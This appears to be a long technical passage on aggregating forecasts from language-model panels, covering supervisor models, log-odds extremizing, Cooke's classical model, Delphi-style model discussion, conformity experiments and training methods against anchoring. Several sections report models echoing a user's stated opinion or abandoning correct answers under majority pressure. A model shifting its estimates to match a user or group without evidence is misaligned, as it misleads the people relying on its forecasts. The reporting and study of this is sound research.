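A panel does not always beat its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of multiple-choice questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. To use the best model instead of the panel, an analyst must know which model is best before the answers are known.

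### A supervising agent

The analyst can have another model produce a final estimate from the panel's forecasts instead of averaging them. Alur and colleagues compared several versions of this approach on ForecastBench questions, with ten forecasts per question.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Supervisor chooses one of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| Supervisor reads all ten and writes its own | 0.1168 |
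| Median of the ten | 0.1138 |
| Mean of the ten | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor investigates disagreements | 0.1125 |

The first two supervisors did worse than a simple average of the forecasts. Alur and colleagues read the supervisors' reasoning and found that they gave too much weight to unusual forecasts. The last supervisor identifies points on which the forecasts disagree, such as the correct base rate, and searches for facts to settle them. It then gives a new probability and a confidence level for the change. The system uses the new probability only if that confidence is high, and otherwise keeps the average.

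This supervisor beat the mean by only 0.0015. Picking one of the ten forecasts at random scored 0.1182 in one table and 0.1199 in another, a difference of 0.0017. Single forecasts vary more than averages do, but the supervisor's gain still needs a larger test. If the gain is real, it probably comes from the extra evidence, since supervisors that only reread the forecasts did not help. For the data centre, a useful supervisor would find out why one model answered 25% and another 60%, then check whether the cooling system had arrived.

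### Pushing the average away from 50%

Alur and colleagues also found that their models hedged, giving perhaps 60% when 85% was justified. They corrected the combined forecast by multiplying its log odds by a constant:

ln[q/(1 − q)] = d × ln[p/(1 − p)],

where p is the original probability and q the corrected one. They took d = √3, about 1.73, from earlier theoretical work instead of fitting it to their own questions. A forecast of 60% becomes 67%, and 85% becomes 95%.

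The correction improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger gain than the supervisor's. Alur and colleagues attribute 0.1076 to correcting the simple mean, but they report the same score for their full system, which includes the supervisor. The figures therefore don't establish that the supervisor still helps once the forecasts have been corrected.

The correction helps only if the forecasts are too cautious and mostly on the right side of 50%. The mean forecast of Douven's models was on the right side for only 51% of the questions, so pushing it further from 50% would make the score worse. Access to evidence may explain the difference from Alur and colleagues' system, which searched the news. When they turned search off for 64 live market questions, its score worsened from 0.100 to 0.361. Before applying the correction, an analyst should therefore check whether forecasts on past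 questions were too cautious, using the same prompt and search tools.

Pushing the average away from 50% also magnifies any shift that the estimates share. With d = √3, the log-odds average from the neutral prompt moves from 40.5% to 34%, and the average from the prompt with the questioner's remark moves from 56% to 60%, so the gap between them grows from about 15 points to about 26.

### Cooke's scores and weights

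Cooke's classical model weights panellists by their answers to seed questions. Panellists give ranges of values instead of the probability of an event. Suppose the seed questions are about how many days late ten recently finished data centres opened. For each data centre, a panellist gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These three values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the true answer with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

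The calibration score compares these probabilities, pₖ, with the shares of true answers that fell in each interval, sₖ. For N seed questions, the analyst computes

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ), summed over the four intervals.

T is zero when the shares match the probabilities exactly. The calibration score is the approximate chance that a perfectly calibrated panellist would get a T at least this large, based on a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A panellist with shares of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% on ten questions has a T of 0.89 and a score of 0.83, the highest possible with ten questions. A panellist with shares of 30%, 20%, 20% and 30%, whose 90% ranges missed the truth on six of the ten questions, has a T of 15.0 and a score of 0.002.

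Small differences between good scores mean very little. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, describe two experts whose answers to ten seed questions differ only in four medians. One expert gets those four medians exactly right but scores 0.39, while the less accurate expert scores 0.83, because the method counts an exact hit as falling in the interval below the median. Hanea and Nane advise against using the score to rank experts who all score above a threshold such as 0.05.

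A panellist could be well calibrated by giving very wide ranges, so a second score rewards narrow ones. The information score for one question is

I = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ),

where rₖ is the width of each interval as a share of the whole range under consideration. That range covers every panellist's percentiles and the true answer, plus 10% on each side. If it runs from 0 to 100 days, percentiles of 40, 50 and 60 days score 1.15, while 10, 50 and 90 days score 0.04. The analyst averages this score over the seed questions.

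Each panellist's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their average information score, and panellists below a chosen calibration cut-off get no weight. Calibration usually has the larger effect because calibration scores can vary by factors of hundreds. A panellist with a calibration score of 0.83 and an information score of 0.5 has a product of 0.415, while one with scores of 0.002 and 1.15 has a product of 0.0023. The first would receive more than 99% of their combined weight even without a cut-off.

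To use these weights for the data centre, the analyst asks each model for percentiles of the opening date. The analyst then turns each model's percentiles into a probability distribution, averages the distributions using the weights, and reads off the probability of an opening by 31 December.

### Performance weights or equal weights

Supporters of performance weights argue that experts who have been more accurate in the past should get more weight. Hanea and Nane report that equal weights often do as well for best estimates, but that performance weights are better for describing uncertainty. This evidence does not transfer directly to event probabilities. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, point out that all of the evidence comes from estimates of quantities, and that scoring event probabilities reliably takes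 many more seed questions. This is less of an obstacle for models, provided the analyst can find enough suitable questions.

Critics object that the weights depend heavily on the analyst's choice of seed questions. They also object that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, which is a rule that gives people their best expected score when they state what they believe. The cut-off can also concentrate almost all the weight on one poor expert. In a study of political violence, all 15 scored experts had calibration scores below 0.001, yet the method gave one of them 98% of the weight. Hanea and Nane suggest that equal weights are much better when everyone is poorly calibrated.

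Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, also points out that the calculation treats seed questions as independent, although one event can affect many of them. If one transformer shortage delayed all the data centres in the seed set, a panellist who failed to foresee it would seem to have made many separate mistakes. In Calleo's simulations, the standard score fell below 0.05 for up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have done so for about 5%.

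Calleo's simplest correction replaces N in the formula for T with an effective number of seed questions. In three published studies with 18 to 21 questions, that number was about 11 to 13, though it depended on assumptions about which questions were related. Suppose the true answer falls outside a panellist's range on 8 of 20 questions, four times above and four times below, and the other 12 answers split evenly around the medians. The usual score is 0.006, but with 11 effective questions it rises to 0.077, which gives much less reason to exclude the panellist.

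The correction made the scores more meaningful but did not improve the combined forecasts. In Calleo's simulations, performance weights without a cut-off reduced the error by roughly 13% to 19% compared with equal weights, with or without the correction. Corrected weights did about as well as uncorrected ones or slightly worse. With a cut-off chosen to maximise the combined forecast's own score, performance weights gained little or nothing over equal weights. The simulated panels were designed to include some better-informed experts, which favours performance weighting.

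This suggests starting with equal weights for each base model. Runs of the same model have the same knowledge, so there is little reason to weight them differently. An analyst with enough seed questions can compute performance weights from half of the questions and adopt them only if they beat equal weights on the other half.

### Keeping seed questions out of training data

A model that has seen the answer to a seed question gets credit for memory instead of judgement. In Douven's study, models were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on questions decided before their training data ended than on later ones. Many of the original 208 questions were old enough for some models to have seen the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second of the 15 models on those 208 questions but ninth on the 94 newer ones, while Llama 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. Weights based on the older questions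 could favour the wrong models.

The safest seed questions are about events that have not happened yet. The analyst records the models' answers and computes the scores once the outcomes are known. Hanea and Nane recommend this for human experts too, for example by asking about figures in an official report due the following month. For the data centre, the analyst could ask about similar projects due to open in October and November. If there is no time to wait, the questions should be about events well after the latest training cut-off in the panel, because developers' stated dates are approximate. Unpublished records, such as a builder's internal completion dates, are another source of questions.

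A model with search tools can find the answers even when they were not in its training data. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of their search results contained information from after the forecast date, often because a publisher had updated an old page. For gpt-oss-120b, leaks appeared in 17% of news searches and affected 57% of the questions. Its Brier score looked better than that of any other model tested, but they rejected the result. For seed questions about past events, it is safer to turn search off and supply a fixed set of documents saved before the outcome.

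Unusual confidence is not a reliable sign that a model has seen an answer. In Douven's study, two Gemini models gave more extreme probabilities on questions from before their cut-off. The Claude models were more accurate on such questions, but their probabilities were not significantly more extreme.

Hanea and Nane recommend publishing all seed questions so that others can check the work, but the published answers may end up in the training data of later models, making the questions less useful for testing those models. The analyst can publish the questions after the forecast is complete and write new ones for the next panel.

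## Letting a panel of models discuss and revise

Averaging the five data-centre estimates of 25%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 60% discards the reasons behind them. The model that answered 25% may have taken into account a news report that the cooling system will be delivered in mid-December, which the other four left out. Discussion can share that fact with the whole panel, but if it conveys only the numbers, the estimates can move closer together without any model gaining new information about the data centre.

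### The procedure

The steps follow Delphi and IDEA.

1. Each panellist gives a private estimate in a fresh chat, with reasons.
2. A facilitator, who can be a person or another model, writes an anonymous summary.
3. Each panellist reads the summary and privately gives a revised estimate, with a reason for any change.
4. The analyst repeats steps 2 and 3 until a stopping rule applies.
5. The analyst combines the estimates and keeps a record of every round.

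For the private estimates, the analyst chooses the panellists and decides what they must write. Using different base models usually adds more variety than assigning personas. The panellists' reasons are most useful if each one names a fact and its source, because the facilitator can then check it against the news reports.

The main choice in writing the summary is whether to include numbers, reasons or both. A summary with numbers might give the range of the estimates, such as 25% to 60%, and their mean, such as 41%. Panellists can then see how unusual their answers are, but they all receive the same anchor. A summary with reasons alone might state that most of the servers have arrived, that the cooling system has not, and that panellists disagree about how long it takes to install. Panellists must then work out what these facts imply. Reasons alone are the safer default when everyone has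 read the same evidence, because another panellist's number adds little to them. If panellists have searched for evidence separately, their numbers may add information that is missing from their stated reasons.

The summary should not recommend a value, mention how many panellists hold each view or name the models. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* describes a study by Burgman and colleagues in which specialists introduced themselves, rated one another's ability and then answered factual questions in their field. Those with the highest ratings were no more accurate than the others. Panellists could likewise defer to a well-known model that is no more accurate than the rest.

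For the revision, the analyst decides whether panellists can see their own earlier estimates. A visible first answer can act as an anchor, as Kumaran and colleagues found, but hiding it can make some models much easier to sway. The analyst should state in the prompt that panellists may keep their original estimates, and ask which fact or argument caused any change. The analyst can then check whether each estimate moved in the direction that the stated reason supports.

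The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of rounds. *An LLM-Based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (Bertolotti and Mari, 2025) used five. A panel can also stop when its estimates are close together, but a panel whose members copy the mean will meet that condition fastest. It makes more sense to stop when a round produces no new fact or argument.

The last choice is whether to average the models' first estimates or their final ones. The final ones are better only if the discussion gave the models new information or arguments.

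### What happens when people discuss their estimates

Delphi has a fairly good record with people. A 1999 review by Rowe and Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than averages of separate estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. They also did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, did worse in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright warned that laboratory versions often differ from real Delphi panels, for example in members' expertise and the feedback they receive.

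In one set of IDEA tests, three-quarters of the Brier scores and two-thirds of the calibration scores improved from the first round to the second. However, people may improve simply because they think about a question twice or look something up between rounds. To show that the discussion caused the improvement, a study also needs a group that revises without hearing from anyone else.

Social influence can also reduce the diversity of a group's answers without improving the collective estimate, according to research cited in *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026). Another risk of unstructured discussion is that groups tend to make more extreme and riskier judgements than their members would make alone (*Improving the Reliability of Judgements*).

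These findings are compatible, because discussion should help when participants know different things. Human experts with different careers often do, whereas five models that were given the same two news reports have less information to exchange.

### Scalable Delphi

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave every role to a model. Each panel had five personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, all running on the same base model. A mediator model summarised the estimates and the arguments for higher and lower values without recommending a figure. A three-round Delphi study with people typically takes three to four months, while one of these two-round model panels repeated a study of ransomware risk in 11 minutes for about $11.

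Most risk estimates can't be checked against a known answer, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on results they could check. They used three cybersecurity benchmarks, BountyBench, Cybench and CyberGym, that report how often various AI agents succeed at tasks such as finding or exploiting software flaws. They hid one result at a time, gave the panel the rest, and asked it to estimate the missing one. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates correlated with the true success rates at 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the mean success rate of the other agents would have produced errors of 12 to 20 points.

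This test used a single round, and the panellists did not see a summary or revise their estimates. It therefore measured how well an average of five personas can do, but did not measure the effect of discussion.

The panels also had helpful evidence. When Lorenz and Fritz withheld the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation fell to −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. Guessing near the mean of the remaining scores can produce a negative correlation, because that mean is slightly lower when a high score is hidden than when a low one is. Naming the agents accounted for most of the recovery. On BountyBench, much of the correlation came from the large differences between kinds of task, and the average correlation within one kind was 0.71. Forecasting an opening date from two news reports is harder than filling a gap in a table of similar results.

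The panellists also gave ranges of plausible values, but these contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating these ranges as calibrated confidence intervals.

They then repeated three studies of human experts' risk estimates with panels of models, this time using two rounds. In one study, the experts had estimated the chance that someone could develop malware with help from a model of a given ability. The two human panels in that study differed by an average of 16.6 points. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from one of the human panels by only 5.0 points, and the Opus 4.1 panel differed from the same human panel by 12.8.

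The model panels agreed less closely with human experts on open-ended counts and some long-range projections. In the ransomware study, the median estimate of the number of attackers using the most capable AI considered was 30 among the human experts, 27 in the GPT-5.1 panel and 175 in the Opus 4.1 panel. In a study of melting ice sheets, the human experts' median estimate of how much the sheets would raise sea level by 2050 under strong warming was 120 millimetres, while both model panels gave about 65. Experts can be wrong, so agreement with them is only indirect evidence of accuracy. Comparing the final estimates does not show what the discussion contributed.

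For the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz did measure how discussion changed the estimates.

| Comparison | Difference in first round | Difference after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Different personas, same base model | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Same persona, different base models | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

Discussion removed about four-fifths of the difference between personas, although the personas shared the same base model and evidence. It hardly affected the difference between base models, but each panel ran on one base model and received only its own summary, so the result does not show that GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 would still disagree in a mixed panel.

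The human experts' estimates in the ransomware study also converged. Lorenz and Fritz's measure of spread fell from 0.73 to 0.55 for people, from 0.49 to 0.19 for Opus 4.1, and from 0.10 to 0.08 for GPT-5.1, whose panellists barely disagreed at the start. About half of the explanations from the two model panels cited the panel's mean or feedback, compared with 0.6% of those from the human experts.

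One advantage of a model panel is that the analyst can restart it from scratch. Lorenz and Fritz added observations from after 2018 to the ice-sheet evidence and repeated the study with GPT-5.1, using new panellists that had no earlier answers to anchor on. The medians fell by 11% to 28%, but it is unknown whether the change was the right size.

### The ransom question

In the ransomware study, discussion also led a panellist to abandon the correct answer. One question asked for the average ransom in a successful attack. The worksheet stated that 30% of victims pay, and that they pay $550,000 on average. The human experts estimated the average among victims who pay, as intended. In each model panel, four of the five panellists multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000, the average across all victims, including those who pay nothing. This misreading was partly reasonable because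 the wording was ambiguous, but it gave most of the panel the wrong anchor.

The fifth Opus 4.1 panellist estimated $575,000. The mediator reported a mean of $254,000 and noted that one expert's estimate was much higher than the rest. That panellist then lowered its estimate to $275,000, writing that it had been an outlier and should moderate. In the GPT-5.1 panel, the panellist with the correct reading kept to it and wrote that the others had probably mixed the size of the ransom with the chance of payment. But it wrote this in the final round, so the other four could not respond.

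When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to specify victims who pay, all ten panellists' first estimates were within 6% of $550,000. Averaging the first estimates under the original wording would not have corrected the error, because most of the panel shared it. One of those estimates was more than three times as high as the others, a sign that something was wrong with the question, but discussion closed most of the gap. A facilitator who sees such a gap should ask each panellist how it interprets the question before any of them revise.

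### Fifty instances of one model

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, used a larger panel to assign probabilities to doubts about a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy. The panel had 50 instances of GPT-4o mini in 40 roles, such as economist and policy analyst. After each round, every instance received summary statistics and the individual responses. The process ended when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 points, or after five rounds.

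The 50 instances ran at a temperature of 1.5, well above the usual setting, to make their answers more diverse. A higher temperature adds random variation but no new knowledge, and the instances probably still shared most of their errors, as repeated runs of one model usually do.

Barrett and colleagues tested the method on 100 Metaculus questions from after the model's training data ended. The panel's forecasts were less extreme than those of the Metaculus crowd and better calibrated, although calibration is only one part of accuracy. The test did not compare the final forecasts with the panel's first round, so it cannot show that the later rounds helped. The panel was wrong more often on questions where the instances disagreed more, although this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053).

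For the safety case, the panel gave seven of the eight doubts a probability between 62% and 73%. One of the seven was that developers have incentives not to shut a system down. Ten repetitions of the whole process gave similar figures, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points. This shows that the method is repeatable, but the estimates could still be wrong, because a mistaken belief shared by the panel would affect every repetition.

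The final forecast was a mean in which each instance was weighted by the inverse of the standard deviation of its answers across rounds, so the instances that changed least counted most. Barrett and colleagues argue that this favours stable and credible contributions. However, an instance may hold its position either because it has good reasons or because it ignores good reasons from others, and its weight is the same in both cases.

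Suppose one data-centre panellist answers 60%, 60% and 61% over three rounds, whatever the others write. Another starts at 45%, then moves to 35% and 30% after reading about the late cooling system. Their standard deviations are about 0.5 and 6.2 points, so the panellist that barely changed its answer gets 13 times the weight of the other. The weighted mean of their last answers is 59%, while the simple mean is 45.5%. A panellist that never changes its answer has a standard deviation of zero, so the formula would give it infinite weight unless the program made an exception.

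The weights also favour panellists whose first estimates are near the group's mean, because they have less reason to revise. Stability across rounds is therefore a poor substitute for a record of accuracy. An analyst who wants to weight by stability should first check that it beats equal weights on past questions.

### Persuasion and conformity

A model on the panel can move toward the others because an argument persuaded it or because it is conforming to the majority. Bertolotti and Mari considered conformity negligible among models, reasoning that no model has a stronger personality than another. Experiments from 2026 contradict this, although they tested answers to factual or mathematical questions rather than probability estimates.

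Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, first measured how many answers would change without influence from others. Five instances of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions separately. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each instance answered again under three conditions: after reconsidering alone, after seeing the other instances' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning.

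The instances changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, so counting all changes after a debate would greatly overstate how much the instances influenced each other. Of the answers that stayed the same when reconsidered alone, 29.3% switched to another instance's answer when the prompt showed the others' answers without reasons. Of these 960 switches, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another.

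Exchanging reasoning made individual instances more accurate but did not help the group. On the disputed questions, individual accuracy was 42.2% after reconsidering alone and 45.9% after reading the others' reasoning. Over all 4,900 questions, a majority vote was right 77.35% of the time in both conditions, and the exchange used 57% more tokens. The group was right 76.22% of the time before any revision, so reconsidering alone could account for its whole improvement.

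In a separate test, Hao and colleagues varied how many of four other panellists gave the correct answer. Accuracy rose from 5.6% when none of them did to 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. A single panellist with the right answer had little influence, which is a poor sign for a panel where only one member has noticed the late cooling system.

Models that share their reasons may still not settle on the best-supported answer. Hao and colleagues gave models a wrong answer from one other panellist and varied the accompanying text. The table shows how often the models adopted the wrong answer.

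| Text from the other panellist | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that the answer is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| General text that does not solve the problem | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible but wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o had already been easy to mislead, so these rates are much higher than they would be in an ordinary debate. The differences within each column are more informative. Text that only resembled reasoning made GPT-4o more likely to accept the wrong answer, but not the other two models. A plausible wrong argument misled all three models most often.

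Hao and colleagues instructed the model instances most likely to adopt another's answer to think independently. This reduced harmful switches by 1.4 points and beneficial ones by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy. Like warnings about a user's opinion, the instruction did not selectively reduce harmful influence.

Ni and Zou looked for signs that a model which joins the majority still computes its original answer. They used questions that require an unstated intermediate step, such as finding an author's country of birth by first identifying the birth city. After the model answered correctly, three scripted panellists all gave the same wrong country without naming any city. As the model began its second answer, the researchers applied the Jacobian lens, a technique that estimates which words a model's internal activity is preparing it to produce.

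After giving in, three of the four models often still represented the original intermediate step. That step appeared among the 100 highest-ranked tokens more often than an unrelated step did. The difference was 85 percentage points for Qwen3.5 4B, 24 for Gemma 4 E4B and 22 for Qwen3.6 27B. It was only 3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, but rose to 25 when the prompt hid the model's first answer. Ni and Zou caution that a model can represent the step without believing the original answer. Even so, unanimous statements can overstate how much the models agree internally.

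Hiding the first answer also changed how often the models gave in.

| Model | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 8% | 89% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 25% | 36% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 39% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 71% |

Three models resisted the other panellists better when they could see their own first answers, and one resisted worse. Their rates of resistance are unlikely to apply to a panel of frontier models, because all four models tested are fairly small and the other panellists repeated one sentence word for word. The choice between showing and hiding first estimates needs testing with the models on the panel.

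Another approach is to control which answers each model sees. In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a selector that decides after each round which other panellists' responses each model will read. A second trained component adjusts how random each model's next answer is. The average results with Qwen3 8B as every panellist were as follows.

| Method | Accuracy, mathematics | Accuracy, other questions | Tokens per mathematics question |
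|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote without debate | 65.2% | 68.2% | 4,500 |
| Debate in which everyone sees everyone | 65.3% | 65.5% | 33,500 |
| Debate with the trained selector | 72.3% | 73.7% | 10,900 |

Ordinary debate did no better than voting in mathematics and worse on the other questions, while using several times as much computation. The selector improved results on both kinds of question, but the comparison favours it because it was trained on questions with known answers and the voting and ordinary debate methods were not. A forecaster would need many questions with known outcomes to train a similar selector. An analyst without them can still limit which panellists see which answers, for example by keeping two panellists out of the discussion as a check on the rest.

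The most direct way to separate persuasion from conformity in probability estimates is to give the same panellist different follow-ups, each in its own copy of the chat. Suppose the panellist that first answered 60% gives an average of 58% when it reconsiders alone, 57% when it reads the others' reasons without their numbers, and 46% when it sees only their numbers. Compared with reconsidering alone, the reasons lowered its estimate by 1 point and the numbers lowered it by 12, so it was mostly following the group. The analyst can also keep the reasons the same and state a false panel mean, 25% in one copy and 60% in another. If the revised estimates differ, the stated mean is affecting them.

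### When the estimates converge without new evidence

In the data-centre example, the facilitator circulates the first five estimates and their mean. No one reports a fact that the others had missed. The panellists revise as follows.

| Round | Estimates | Mean | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25, 35, 40, 45, 60% | 41.0% | 40% | 35 points |
| Second | 38, 40, 41, 42, 45% | 41.2% | 41% | 7 points |

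The mean has barely moved, but the spread has shrunk by four-fifths. Someone who sees only the second row will conclude that the panel is confident of an answer near 41%. The usual 95% confidence interval for the mean of five estimates would narrow from 25–57% to 38–44%. Both intervals are too narrow because they assume independent errors, and the second is worse because each panellist has now seen the others' answers.

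The individual revisions may be reasonable, because if all five models are equally good and have read the same reports, there is little reason to prefer any one model's figure to the average. But it is a mistake to treat their agreement afterwards as five separate confirmations, since the discussion added no new information about the building site.

For this reason, the analyst should keep the first-round spread and report it with the final estimate. Lorenz and Fritz recommend first-round spread and disagreement between base models as better signals of uncertainty than the final spread. They also find that spread is better at showing where uncertainty is greatest than at measuring its size, so 25–60% is not a confidence interval either. The range still shows that one model, given the same evidence, gave a late opening a much higher probability than the average. A company that would rent backup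 servers if the chance of an on-time opening were as low as 25% would want to know about that model's estimate and the reasons for it.

Panellists can also converge for a good reason. Suppose the 25% panellist points out the mid-December delivery date, the others check the report, and the estimates become 20%, 24%, 25%, 28% and 30%. The spread falls to 10 points, but this time the mean also drops, from 41% to 25%, and everyone can name the fact that lowered it. A shift in the mean doesn't prove that the evidence persuaded the panel, since a panel can follow one forceful member in the wrong direction. The analyst can test the argument by adding the delivery date to the neutral prompt as a separate line and collecting new first-round estimates in fresh chats. If the new estimates also average about 25%, the date was enough to lower them without group pressure. If they stay near 41%, the original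 first-round mean is the safer figure to report.

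## Training and editing models to resist anchoring and echoing

Most people who type "I'd say 80%" into a chat have no analyst to remove the remark from the prompt or run a panel. A developer can change the model so that such remarks move its estimates less for every user. Training uses examples of better answers to adjust the model's weights, which are the numbers it has learned. Editing removes selected weights or alters the model's internal activity while it answers. Outsiders can train or edit an open model, but users of closed models depend on the developer.

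Each method needs a signal that separates good answers from bad ones.

| Method | Signal |
|---|---|
| BayesSFT and BayesDPO | The model's own probabilities, combined by Bayes' rule |
| Consistency training | The model's answer to the neutral prompt |
| Outcome-based training | Whether the event happened |
| Activation steering | How internal activity differs between prompts that encourage a bias and prompts that discourage it |
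| Weight pruning | Examples of the model giving in to a user |

### BayesSFT and BayesDPO

Atwell and colleagues developed two training methods that do not require correct answers. Both reward the model when its estimates are consistent with each other. In the earlier example, the model's probabilities implied that news of the grid connection should raise its estimate from 40% to 57%, so the methods would favour answers near 57%.

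BayesSFT uses supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers.

1. Using prompts without opinions, ask the model for the probabilities that Bayes' rule needs and for its estimate after learning the evidence.
2. In each of the three BASIL tasks, keep the 200 questions on which that estimate came closest to the consistent one.
3. Train the model to give the same estimate when the evidence stands alone, when a third party holds an opinion, and when the user does.

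BayesDPO adapts direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. People usually mark the better answer, but BayesDPO marks whichever is closer to the consistent estimate. If the candidates are 55% and 70% and the consistent estimate is 57%, training makes the model more likely to answer 55% relative to 70%.

Atwell and colleagues applied both methods to Llama 3.2 1B. The table shows its average log-odds shifts when it answered once per question.

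| Version | Total shift | Abstract to third party | Third party to user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.16 | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| BayesSFT | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| BayesDPO | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

An appendix gives the total for BayesSFT as 0.03, but 0.78 agrees with the sum of its two parts.

BayesSFT removed nine-tenths of the extra shift that occurs when an opinion comes from the user rather than a third party, but only a third of the total shift after the user's opinion. Starting from a neutral 40%, the original model would give 39% after a third party's optimistic opinion and 68% after the user's. The BayesSFT model would give 56% and 59%. The gap shrank mainly because the third party now has much more influence, so a test that compared only the user with the third party would make the training look far more successful than it was.

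The training target was the same number in all three conditions, so a model that had learned it perfectly would not shift. One possible explanation is that the two prompts with opinions are worded almost identically, so it is easier to learn to answer them alike than to match both to the abstract prompt. The third-party shift would also rise if training had lowered the abstract estimates, and the shifts alone cannot rule this out.

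When the model answered each question five times, BayesSFT worsened the total shift from 0.51 to 0.77. BayesDPO reduced it to 0.34, halving the extra response to the user and leaving the response to third parties almost unchanged. The evidence for BayesDPO is therefore stronger, but it comes from only one very small model.

Both methods significantly reduced the gap between the model's estimates and the consistent ones, which partly tests whether the model updates by the warranted amount. With five answers per question, however, where the model had already updated too far, BayesSFT increased the error added by the user's opinion from 0.14 to 0.22, compared with 0.11 after BayesDPO. The training also gives every opinion zero weight, even one from a user whose record justifies moving the estimate from 40% to 54%.

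Atwell and colleagues report no accuracy scores for the trained models. Training on the most consistent answers, as BayesSFT does, could teach overconfidence, because a model that answers 100% both before and after seeing the evidence is perfectly consistent.

They also tested a correction that improves accuracy without training. It replaces the model's initial probabilities with ones that fit the observed frequencies, then multiplies the odds of the later estimates by the same factor. This improved the average Brier score of the initial estimates from 0.296 to 0.158, but the total shift for Llama 3.2 1B only fell from 1.16 to 1.15. This kind of calibration cannot remove echoing because it adds the same amount to the log odds with and without the opinion, which cancels when the analyst subtracts one from the other.

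### Consistency training

Consistency training rewards a model for giving the same answer with and without a biasing text. The developer records the model's answer to a neutral prompt, adds a number or an opinion to the prompt, and trains the model to give the recorded answer anyway. BayesSFT is a version that first uses Bayes' rule to select the answers.

The main advantage is that the developer doesn't need to know any outcomes, so questions about next year's events work as well as old ones, and a program can add thousands of different remarks to them. The developer can also measure the error on every question. If the model answers 40% to the neutral prompt and 55% when a remark with no value as evidence is added, the error is 15 points.

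That condition may not hold for a questioner's opinion. If the training prompts include "I was on site last week and I'd say 80%" and the target is always the neutral answer, the model may learn to ignore site visits. The developer could avoid this by including remarks that should change the estimate. For example, the target might stay at 40% when the prompt describes a questioner who is no better than chance, but rise to 54% when it describes one whose remarks have a likelihood ratio of 1.75.

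Consistency training also copies any errors in the neutral answers. The developer therefore needs to measure accuracy separately, and to test the shift with kinds of remark not used in training. The BayesSFT result shows why the second check matters, since that model's answers to two kinds of prompt became consistent with each other but moved away from its answers to the third.

### Training on outcomes

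Outcome-based training scores forecasts after the events are decided, usually with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. If the true chance of an event is q and the model answers p, its expected Brier score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

Suppose the data centre's true chance of opening on time is 40%. An answer of 40% has an expected score of 0.24. If a worthless remark raises the answer to 55%, the expected score worsens by 0.15², or 0.0225. Training would discourage this only if such remarks appear in the training prompts, because with only neutral prompts the model never makes the mistake during training and the scoring rule can't penalise it.

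Adding opinions that are usually right to the training prompts would teach the model to follow opinions. If the questioners in the training data were right 90% of the time, whether or not the event happened, the model would learn to move from 40% to 86% when a questioner predicted the event. It would then echo a real questioner whose remarks have a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. The training prompts therefore need both good and bad opinions, along with information that helps the model tell them apart.

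The penalty is also hard to detect from single outcomes. In the example, the difference between the scores for 55% and 40% has a standard deviation of about 0.147, so it takes about 170 similar questions for the average penalty to reach twice its standard error.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, to forecast 1,028 Polymarket events that were decided after the model's release. The model forecast each event on several dates. Each time, it searched the news published by that date, could run calculations, and gave probabilities. Its reward depended on the event's outcome.

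The next table gives the results on later events, from March to May 2026. These Brier scores add the squared errors for every possible answer, so a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.50 instead of the usual 0.25.

| Version | Forecast-Dojo questions | FutureX questions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.771 | 0.680 |
| Before training | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 0.540 |
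| Trained on several dates per event | 0.626 | 0.528 |

Training improved the model's accuracy, but it was still less accurate than human crowds. On the Forecast-Dojo questions, the probability it gave to the actual outcome was typically about two-thirds of the crowd's, up from about half before training.

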